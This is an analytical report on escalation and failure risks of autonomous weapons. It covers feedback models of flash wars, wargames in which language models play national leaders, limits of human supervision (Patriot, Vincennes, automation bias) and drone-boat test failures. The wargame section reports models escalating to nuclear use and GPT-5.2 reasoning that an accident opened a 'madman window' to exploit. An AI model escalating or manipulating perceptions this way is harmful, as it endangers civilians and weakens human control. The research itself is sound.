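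At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling eased, buyers came back and prices began to rise. The pause worked without anyone correcting or switching off the original program, which kept selling until 2:51.

The 9 per cent rule was probably too weak to cause a runaway fall by itself. If each contract the program sold changed hands *k* times within a minute, the program would sell another 0.09 × *k* contracts in the next minute for each one it had sold. Its sales would therefore keep growing on their own only if each contract changed hands more than 11 times a minute. This rough calculation suggests that other sellers and the loss of buyers caused much of the fall.

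The selling program's logic was arguably faulty, since its owner is unlikely to have wanted it to ignore the price. The high-frequency programs did roughly what their owners wanted, but together they produced a crash that helped almost nobody. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* warned in 2015 that autonomous weapons could produce a similar "flash war".

### A simple feedback model

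Two numbers are enough for a simple model of the fight in the strait. Country A answers each of B's actions with *a* times the force, and B answers each of A's with *b* times the force. One round trip, meaning a reply from each side, multiplies the exchange by *a* × *b*. After *n* round trips:

size of the exchange = starting size × (*a* × *b*)^*n*

If one side replies with *a* times the force it receives and the other with *b* times, the exchange grows when *a* × *b* is greater than 1 and dies away when it is less. If both sides reply with 20 per cent more force than they received, *a* × *b* is 1.44. After ten round trips the exchange is about 38 times its starting size, although each commander could truthfully describe every reply as only slightly stronger than the attack before it.

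Country B can end the exchange alone, but matching A's force is not enough. If A keeps replying with 1.2 times the force it receives, the exchange shrinks only if B replies with less than about 0.83 times the force it receives. A program designed to match each attack can also escalate by accident. If B's sensors overstate every attack by a fifth, its program will reply with 1.2 times the force A actually used.

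Whether people can step in depends on how long each round trip takes. Ten round trips take five days if ministers meet before every reply and each round trip lasts 12 hours, but ten minutes if each lasts one minute. The table assumes that people need ten minutes to learn of the exchange, decide to stop it and get the order through, and that each side replies with 1.2 times the force used against it.

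| Time per round trip | Round trips in ten minutes | Size of the exchange when people step in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0 | Starting size |
| 5 minutes | 2 | About 2 times |
| 1 minute | 10 | About 38 times |
| 30 seconds | 20 | About 1,470 times |

This is only an illustration, and the values of *a* and *b* do not come from any real force. A patrol would run out of missiles long before it reached the last row. Real replies also come in jumps, such as from a warning to a shot, and commanders may become more cautious or more aggressive as losses mount. The model is more useful for comparing reaction times. If the weapons complete ten round trips in the time people take to act, most of the fight may be over before anyone can stop it.

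### Wargames and simulated crises

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame involving AI and autonomous systems, run by the American research institute RAND. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which a side's deliberate actions escalate a conflict without anyone intending it. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. A government that switched its boats to automatic fire for this reason would also shorten the time between one side's action and the other's response, just when it most needed that time. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. It called the work exploratory, and one wargame can show how escalation might happen but not how often it would happen between real forces.

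Later researchers put language models in the role of national leaders. The best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest because it used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) explains that in each run, a single model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that included peace talks and nuclear attack. Rivera's team tested five models, with ten runs of each simulation. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

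Elbaum and Panter then repeated part of the experiment with a small model that had little safety training, scoring each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. Telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted lowered the average score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Making its answers less random lowered the score by up to 48 per cent. The model took about six nuclear actions over ten runs with the original instructions and none with the de-escalation instruction.

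They conclude that it is too early to restrict such models in national security work. But their scores do not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. A government would want to know what the country had given up by showing restraint.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 simulated crises, totalling 329 turns, run at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. AI Frontiers describes this as reaching for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", but the figure is a share of games, not of decisions. After a nuclear threat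 or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something.

Payne also included accidents, which makes the games more relevant to malfunctioning weapons. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of triggering an accident that replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. The side that had the accident knew about it, but its rival saw only the resulting action. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident pushed a lesser choice to the top of the scale. Some of Payne's footnotes, however, describe these as deliberate choices. Models sometimes tried to exploit their own accidents. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that an accident had opened a "'madman' window", because its rival might now believe it would escalate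 unpredictably.

Payne's rules encouraged escalation, or in terms of the feedback model, replying with more force than was received. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. GPT-5.2 also crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use more often when there was a deadline, doing so in every game with one and in 17 per cent of games without. The games with deadlines used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

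An earlier study by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), shows how much models' willingness to escalate depends on the set-up. Models facing three geopolitical scenarios could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. They escalated once in more than 700 valid decisions.

The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI, 2026), collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models across 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models chose threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

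Jensen's team also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. Jensen's team cites *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which found that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. An opponent would have little basis for predicting such a system's next reply.

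These percentages come from simulations in which models played or advised heads of state and researchers set the options and their consequences, so they are not probabilities of war. Jensen's team had no human answers for comparison. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis and found that the models could be more aggressive. But experts in a game don't face real deaths either, so their choices are an imperfect guide to what leaders would do. In *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, Heath (2023) warns against relying on games designed to simulate combat for answers to political questions, such as how to control escalation.

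The simulations with language models also leave out the speed that makes the strait dangerous, because their players exchanged written moves in turns or answered one question at a time. To better match conditions in the strait, an experiment would run two sets of weapon software against each other, each written by a team that did not know the other's rules.

### Who decides to escalate

Sceptics argue that political leaders will keep control of escalation. AI Frontiers points out that leaders rarely give up their most important decisions, and cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese armed forces, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, cites the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch. *Artificial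 Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that stability between nuclear powers will depend fundamentally on whether each can still retaliate after an attack, and that some of the risks from AI may fall as people gain experience with it.

Forces with conventional weapons rarely have permission to start hostilities either, because peacetime rules of engagement usually limit them to self-defence. If both patrols in the strait may only defend themselves, neither should fire first.

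The sceptics are convincing about nuclear launches, but less so about the first shots in a crisis. Suppose tension rises and the leaders of both governments decide to send more drone boats into the strait. Each side then jams the other's radio links, so operators can no longer authorise their boats to fire. Scharre notes that autonomy could let uncrewed craft defend themselves without communications, which is one reason armed forces may want it. The software on such a boat must determine whether an attack has begun. If it wrongly detects one, the boat fires first while following a rule that allows only self-defence, and the other side has good reason to think the shot was deliberate.

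Leaders would still decide what to do next, but they might have a poor account of what happened. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by the US Air Force's Air University, notes that political leaders get their information and options from commanders whose work increasingly depends on these systems. If B's boats recorded A's warning radar as an attack, B's president will probably be told that A attacked.

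A short clash that leaves two governments with a harder choice is therefore more plausible than a long war fought entirely by machines. Governments may find it easier to back down after losing uncrewed boats, since there are no dead sailors to avenge, but the absence of a crew also makes sending the boats less risky. A third country could also be drawn in. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes autonomous weapons in a proxy war hitting a great power's forces by mistake. It calls such conflicts "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of war between great powers, but notes that rivals de-escalated under severe pressure during the Cold War.

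### Trading halts and pauses in combat

The five-second pause in 2010 worked partly because one exchange handled all E-mini trading and could stop everyone at once. According to the futures industry association FIA, traders can still submit new orders during such a pause, and the exchange matches them against those already waiting. Low prices also gave buyers a reason to return. An advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

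Opposing states have no shared exchange that could pause both sides. Scharre said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a flash war would have no equivalent way to call a timeout. Stopping is also riskier in combat than in trading, where a pause applies to everyone, because a patrol that stops firing may lose its boats to one that continues. A five-second pause would also do little to help people find out who fired first.

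Each side could limit its own weapons without an agreement. Defense One suggests "human circuit breakers", people who can halt an autonomous system when it begins to fail, but these people need a working link to the weapon. A stricter rule would allow a boat one defensive reply, then require it to withdraw until a person authorised more. In the feedback model, this reduces *b* to zero after the first reply, whatever the other side does, and it works even when the radio is jammed. However, an enemy who learned the rule could provoke the one reply and then attack the retreating boats.

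Governments could also agree to avoid the actions most likely to set off a fight. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 that their warships would not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships. A similar ban on pointing targeting radars at patrol boats would have prevented the first step in the strait. A shared ceasefire signal that both sides' weapons obeyed automatically would be closer to a trading halt. But each side would have to trust the other to obey it, and an attacker could send the signal just before striking.

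*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) recommends confidence-building measures, in which states share some information about the AI systems they deploy, though it acknowledges that the measures are imperfect. Fujimoto and Benz want states to set up ways to communicate about AI accidents before they deploy autonomous weapons. They cite Meserole, who warned in a discussion of AI in nuclear command that a crisis would be exceedingly difficult to calm once one country had interpreted another's accident as an attack.

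A hotline would help, but a government might not know why its own model fired, so it could not promise that the model would not fire again. A government that attacked on purpose could also claim that its boat malfunctioned. Pulling back its other boats while making the call would be more convincing, because the government would be giving up some control of the strait.

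## Whether human supervisors can stop a failure in time

The usual safeguard against a failing weapon is a human supervisor who can halt it. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and decide to intervene. The weapon must then receive the order and carry it out. If these steps take longer than the weapon needs to attack, the supervisor cannot prevent the attack.

### Five steps and a deadline

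The table compares an air defence crew with the operator of a drone that carries several missiles and searches an area for hours. The figures are assumptions, except for the 60 seconds, which is roughly how long the Patriot crew had before it shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

| Step | Air defence crew | Operator of a searching drone |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Understanding | 20 seconds | 4 minutes |
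| Deciding | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Transmitting the order | 2 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Weapon complying | 3 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Total | 45 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Time until the first wrong attack | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time from then until the next | Seconds, in a mass attack | 30 minutes |

The air defence crew notices the problem in 10 seconds and stops the failure with 15 seconds to spare. If the crew took 30 seconds to notice, it would be five seconds too late.

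The drone's mission is much slower, but its operator still cannot prevent the first attack. The drone may search for hours, but there is no error to correct until it mistakes something for a target, and it fires half a minute later. The operator has time to prevent the second attack. Making the drone wait 15 minutes before every attack would give the operator time to prevent the first one too, but many real targets would have moved by then.

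Understanding a failure can easily take longer than any other step in stopping it, and a fuller explanation from the computer may add to the delay. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, treat the person and the machine as two decision loops that may run at very different speeds. In their example, an AI adviser gives air traffic controllers recommendations that might change too often to follow or need more thought than a busy controller has time for. After a few such experiences, a controller might ignore the adviser or accept its recommendations without understanding them. The example is hypothetical, so it can't show how often this happens, but an air defence operator has even less time than a controller to read recommendations.

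### Hawley's work with Patriot crews

After the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the general commanding the US Army's air defence centre asked how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The question reached John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) considers it unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance. People are very poor at watching a machine that almost always works. When it fails, they are slow to notice and need time to work out what is happening before they can do anything useful.

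In automatic mode, the Patriot gives operators few points at which they can influence the battery's choices. Its engineers adapted the logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A nearly autonomous defence made sense for Safeguard because a nuclear attack would justify very high risks. The Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and misidentification is much more likely.

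Hawley's early studies had found the automatic mode unsuitable for use against aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews needed it to engage fast Iraqi missiles. After the war, the Army was very pleased with the Patriot and trusted the automatic mode more. It then assigned less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley thinks it should have done the opposite. A supervisor needs to know how the software makes decisions to recognise a bad one, so automation often increases the training a crew needs. Crews instead practised rote drills, which left them as unprepared for unusual situations as the software was.

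He concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A Patriot in automatic mode may therefore have a crew but no effective human supervision.

This is only Hawley's account of one weapon, and he had no comparison group of better-trained crews. But he described the dangers in a 1992 paper, and a senior member of the team that investigated the 2003 incidents later told him it had predicted everything that happened. Hawley makes a more modest claim, that specialists can predict the kinds of error well but not how many will occur or when.

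The Army has since increased oversight of decisions to fire, and it teaches crews to question the computer's classifications. According to Hawley, the Army had not lengthened training much by 2017, and similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

Closer human control can also keep a weapon from firing in time. After the second shootdown in 2003, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took the Patriot out of the war, because there is often no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. He still favours near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack, where a crew that checked every target would be too slow.

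### Supervision on paper

For about 20 years, American air and missile defences had to operate under "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody clearly defined. Developers and users could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The problem persists. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

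*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American unit using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. On those figures, each person handles about a hundred times as much work. Some of the saved labour was probably clerical, but if some of it was checking targets, either the software now does that checking or each target gets much less checking.

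Supervision is more likely to be effective when the operator has information that did not come from the weapon, enough time to use it, permission to say no, and a control that works. Losing the radio link removes that control. An earlier wording of the Department of Defense's directive required designers of semi-autonomous drones to ensure that a drone that lost its link would not select and attack targets that no operator had chosen. The drone could still finish an attack on a target the operator had already selected.

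That rule cannot work for an autonomous weapon, which is designed to select its own targets. A supervised drone that loses its link becomes unsupervised unless its software makes it stop attacking. But if it always stops, an enemy can disarm it with a jammer. The same wording allowed supervised weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. In those roles, the supervisor can sit close to the weapon and may not need a radio.

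According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), autonomous weapons are attractive partly because they can operate where communications links fail. An article in War on the Rocks accepts that humans will not always be able to supervise them, and argues for dropping terms such as "on the loop" because they falsely imply continuous oversight. It points out that even conventional weapons lack such oversight, and that the important human judgment comes before launch. This is a fair description of an artillery shell, which nobody can call back, but it is less reassuring for a drone that can keep choosing new targets for hours.

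In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose that officers command autonomous weapons more as they command people, by setting the intent, the limits and the acceptable risk and then leaving them to act. They concede that machines can meet several principles of this style of command only in some contexts. Clear limits set before launch may well prevent some failures, but they don't help anyone stop a failure they don't cover.

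### Experiments on automation bias

Even a supervisor with a working link and enough time may still defer to the computer. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's answer more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each one as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI program, and they could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

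Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with some, and 16 per cent among those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, though the differences are modest. Changing an answer isn't always a mistake. In practice rounds, which had no time limit, the average participant got 53 per cent right, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to take advice.

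Kahn and her co-authors ran the same experiment in May 2025 on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which appear to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where it was right. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but this made almost no difference to the public.

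The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, and concludes that distrust of algorithms is much more common than excessive trust. The counts don't support this. Cadets are recorded as rejecting correct advice in 229 of 516 rounds, but the advice was right in only about half of the rounds (roughly 258). For all 229 to be real rejections, cadets would have to have been wrong at first in nearly nine out of ten of those, although they scored 77 per cent in practice. Most of the 229 were probably cadets who already had the right answer and kept it.

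The result on wrong advice is sounder, but its cause is uncertain. West Point's teaching about AI may explain it, but so may the three years between the two surveys or the fact that the cadets were volunteers. The task was also easier than working at a weapon's control station, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. An operator who sees the label "hostile" first may never form an independent view. The experiment also could not test errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alarm sounds. In automatic mode, these errors matter most, because doing nothing lets the weapon fire.

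Other research suggests that people show less automation bias when they have a stake in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. Bias was much weaker in the studies that did find it among experts doing realistic tasks. That is encouraging for soldiers, who have strong reasons to care about the answer. However, Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Improving a weapon's software may therefore make its supervisors less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

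### The USS Vincennes

The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite kind of mistake in 1988, when they shot down an airliner that their Aegis computer had correctly recorded as climbing. The timings below come from the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. One of its guns had jammed, and it had heeled over in a sharp turn at 30 knots. An operator checking the aircraft's identification signal picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had pointed his equipment at the airfield and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away.

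The captain learned of the supposed fighter about four minutes before he decided to fire. It was heading for his ship and did not answer warnings. His air defence adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but the captain waited. Then a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and by the end he was shouting. The adviser passed this on without looking at the display in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, when the airliner was above 13,000 feet.

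| Period before the decision to fire | Length |
|---|---|
| From first detection | 7 minutes 5 seconds |
| From the captain learning of a possible threat | About 4 minutes |
| The captain's final window for deciding | Less than 1 minute |
| From the first report of a descent | 20 to 30 seconds |

The adviser needed only a moment to check the altitude, so lack of time doesn't fully explain the error. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced they know what is happening reject information that conflicts with it. Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this independently.

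Kahn and her co-authors present the case as an example of people wrongly rejecting an algorithm, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew overruled it. The official investigation contradicts this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that people still had to judge this themselves. The crew failed to use good altitude data, but Aegis gave them no identification of the aircraft type to overrule.

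It is therefore unclear whether a more automated ship would have spared the airliner. Software that read the altitude correctly would not have falsely reported a descent. But if its rules had treated an F-14 code, a closing course and unanswered warnings as proof of an attack, it might have fired at 20 miles, where the captain held fire. The military's reviewers disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crowe doubted that it settled the captain's decision, while General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal.

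### Comparing human and machine error

Tired or frightened people will keep hitting the wrong targets, which is the best argument for letting machines decide more. A machine does not need sleep, and its sensors may detect things a soldier would miss. If it hit the wrong target less often than people did in the same conditions, requiring a human decision would lead to more deaths.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), who led Rangers in Afghanistan, describes a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. About 20 hours in, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing on his patrol. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

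Ramos accepts that AI might have prevented this by combining the reports and pointing out contradictions, but he still wants a person to decide in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt, hiding or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers can judge which from behaviour and context, while a computer only compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer things they could misidentify.

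His distinction between environments is persuasive, but his claim that AI can never make such judgments on the ground is much harder to establish. Software can already use some behaviour and context, and in his own case an experienced leader used everything available and was still wrong. The case better supports his narrower proposal, since a machine that could only point out a contradiction would have left the leader free to hold fire or overrule it.

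Nobody has good figures that directly compare how often soldiers and machines misjudge a scene. Getting such figures would require both to judge the same scenes under the same pressure, with a reliable record of what was really there. Even then, an average error rate would not show the danger of a whole fleet failing together.

### Stopping the second attack

Supervisors sometimes prevent the first error, especially when the weapon has to wait for approval and the operator can see the target independently. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice they received. But the first error often comes before anyone suspects a fault, when the supervisor has the least time and trusts the machine most. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in that position.

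People did better at stopping further shootdowns. After the Air Force took away the crews' authority to fire, no Patriot launched again in that campaign. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because no more enemy missiles came and an earlier attempt to prevent a repeat had failed. Still, the commanders knew by then that the system could be badly wrong, which the crews had not known in the last minute before firing.

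If the drone in the first table carries four missiles and an operator with that knowledge stops it ten minutes after the first mistake, it makes one wrong attack instead of four. A supervisor thus mainly shortens how long a failure lasts, which helps little when single-use munitions are already in the air.

Supervisors can stop a failure only if somebody finds out that the first attack was wrong. If the software wrongly reports that the drone destroyed an armoured vehicle, even an attentive operator with a perfect radio link will let the drone continue. An army could require a person to examine pictures of the first strike before allowing a second. That might add a few minutes per target in a slow search mission, but an air defence crew facing a mass attack would not have time for this.

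## How the risk differs between air, sea, land, cyber and nuclear forces

Whether a wrong target report kills anyone depends heavily on where the weapon is. If a torpedo mistakes a rock for a submarine, the torpedo is wasted, but a drone that mistakes a minibus for a troop carrier kills the passengers. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car, which is much less dangerous on a closed track than on a street full of pedestrians.

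The table lists the factors that determine how much damage a failing weapon could do. The entries are rough judgements about typical weapons, since nobody has measured all six kinds of force on one scale.

| | Air and air defence | Sea surface | Undersea | Land | Cyber | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians present | Airliners, and people below | Few, on ships | Almost none | Many | Wherever there are computers | Whole cities |
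| Speed of engagement | Seconds to minutes | Minutes | Minutes to hours | Seconds to minutes | Seconds | Minutes to decide |
| Contact after launch | Good unless jammed | Patchy on long missions | Almost none | Often jammed | Often none | Good for bombers, none for missiles |
| Reach | A few to thousands of km | Thousands of km | Hundreds of km or more | A few to tens of km | Any connected network | Intercontinental |
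| Ammunition | A few to dozens of missiles | A few to dozens of missiles | A few torpedoes | Often one warhead | No limit | Few warheads, each catastrophic |
| Identical units | Dozens to hundreds | Dozens to hundreds | A few to dozens | Thousands or more | Unlimited copies | Hundreds |
| Ease of recall | Easy for aircraft, hard for missiles | Possible with a working link | Only when it next listens | Hard | Very hard | Possible for bombers only |

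Weapons within a category also differ a lot. The air category includes both the Phalanx gun, which reaches only a few kilometres from its ship, and drones that could cross a continent. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn that criticisms of one military AI system do not always apply to another, and claims about a whole domain need the same caution.

### Air and air defence

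Air defence crews have very little time, and friendly aircraft share the sky with the missiles the crews are trying to stop. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, had been firing drones and missiles at the ships. People decided to fire, so this was not an autonomous engagement, but they relied on data links and software that an autonomous ship would also need.

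The failure began in the picture of the sky that ships and fighters shared. They exchanged positions through a data link called Link 16, which had worked badly for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's IFF equipment, which should have marked the jets as friendly, also failed intermittently. One fault kept it from matching identifications to the tracks the ships shared. The sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working.

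Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had landed. Two jets returning to their carrier therefore appeared as "unknown", and the cruiser's crew mistook them for Houthi anti-ship missiles. The cruiser fired at both within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target. Somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

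The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. An automatic system launching two missiles a minute could have fired about ten before an order came, if it had misidentified that many aircraft.

In its public summary, reprinted by Seawaves, the Navy attributes the accident to a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion, and does not mention the equipment. Yet a senior officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the accident. Both sets of problems probably contributed. Other ships had the same software problem but did not shoot down a friendly jet, and the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.

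Two incidents in 2026 also show how hard it is to tell friend from enemy in the air. In March, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by CENTCOM, which runs American operations in the Middle East. All six crew members survived. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter was suspected. On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CENTCOM, quoted in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

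No public evidence links either incident to an autonomous weapon. There is also no public count of the friendly aircraft that passed safely, which is needed for a fair comparison with software.

### Sea surface

The sea has fewer things to mistake for a target. At the 1 per cent error rate that produced about 100 false tanks in a crowded district, a patrol boat that passes 20 civilian vessels a day would make only one mistake every five days. But a boat can stay out for weeks. In a month it would make about six mistakes, and at ten knots it could travel more than 13,000 kilometres, much of it far from anyone who could check what it had found.

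Long missions also make it easy for supervision to lapse. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined a collision on Lake Erie between a recreational boat and an uncrewed research vessel belonging to NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, and found that the research vessel was hard to detect and was not properly monitored (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). That vessel was unarmed and worked on a lake in peacetime, where monitoring should be easier than in a war.

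Three tests of American military drone boats went wrong between May and July 2025. In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats that used Lattice, Anduril's control software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and personnel were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal reported this in November 2025, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprints the passage. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the software's configuration immediately.

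The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same Journal article, reports that over a dozen boats idled, so perhaps not all 30 failed. According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril blamed a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed, and argued that large exercises are the right place to find such problems. That is a fair defence of testing, but it doesn't answer the sailors' complaint that the company's representatives had misguided them.

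The cause of the second failure is clearer. On 23 June a towboat was pulling a drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. The drone, a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), ran software from the defence company L3Harris, and its autonomous mode was supposed to stay off until it was well out to sea. But an operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the safety lock, and the drone switched to autonomous mode, according to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026).

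In that mode, the drone had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was still tied to the towboat. It sped off, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. Then it turned and came back fast, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his own boat between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat picked the man up three minutes after the drone had sped off.

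An operator sent the message by mistake, and faulty logic made it dangerous. The tow rope was probably shorter than 80 metres. If so, the drone could never get far enough from the towboat, because it dragged the towboat along. The rule about keeping its distance made sense in open water, but it had no exception for a boat under tow. The Navy's statement, in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, mentions only an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on". Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their current mode prominently.

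In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit the stalled boat's side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and cited one unnamed person with direct knowledge, who said both the June and July accidents came from a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy declined to comment. The public evidence does not show why the second boat failed to avoid the first.

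When they failed, the May boats stopped and the June boat moved. Stopping is usually safer for an armed boat, as long as its weapons stop too, but the July collision showed that a stationary boat is still a hazard to everything around it. None of the boats that failed carried live ammunition. According to Manson, the people running the programme weren't yet comfortable arming an uncrewed vessel.

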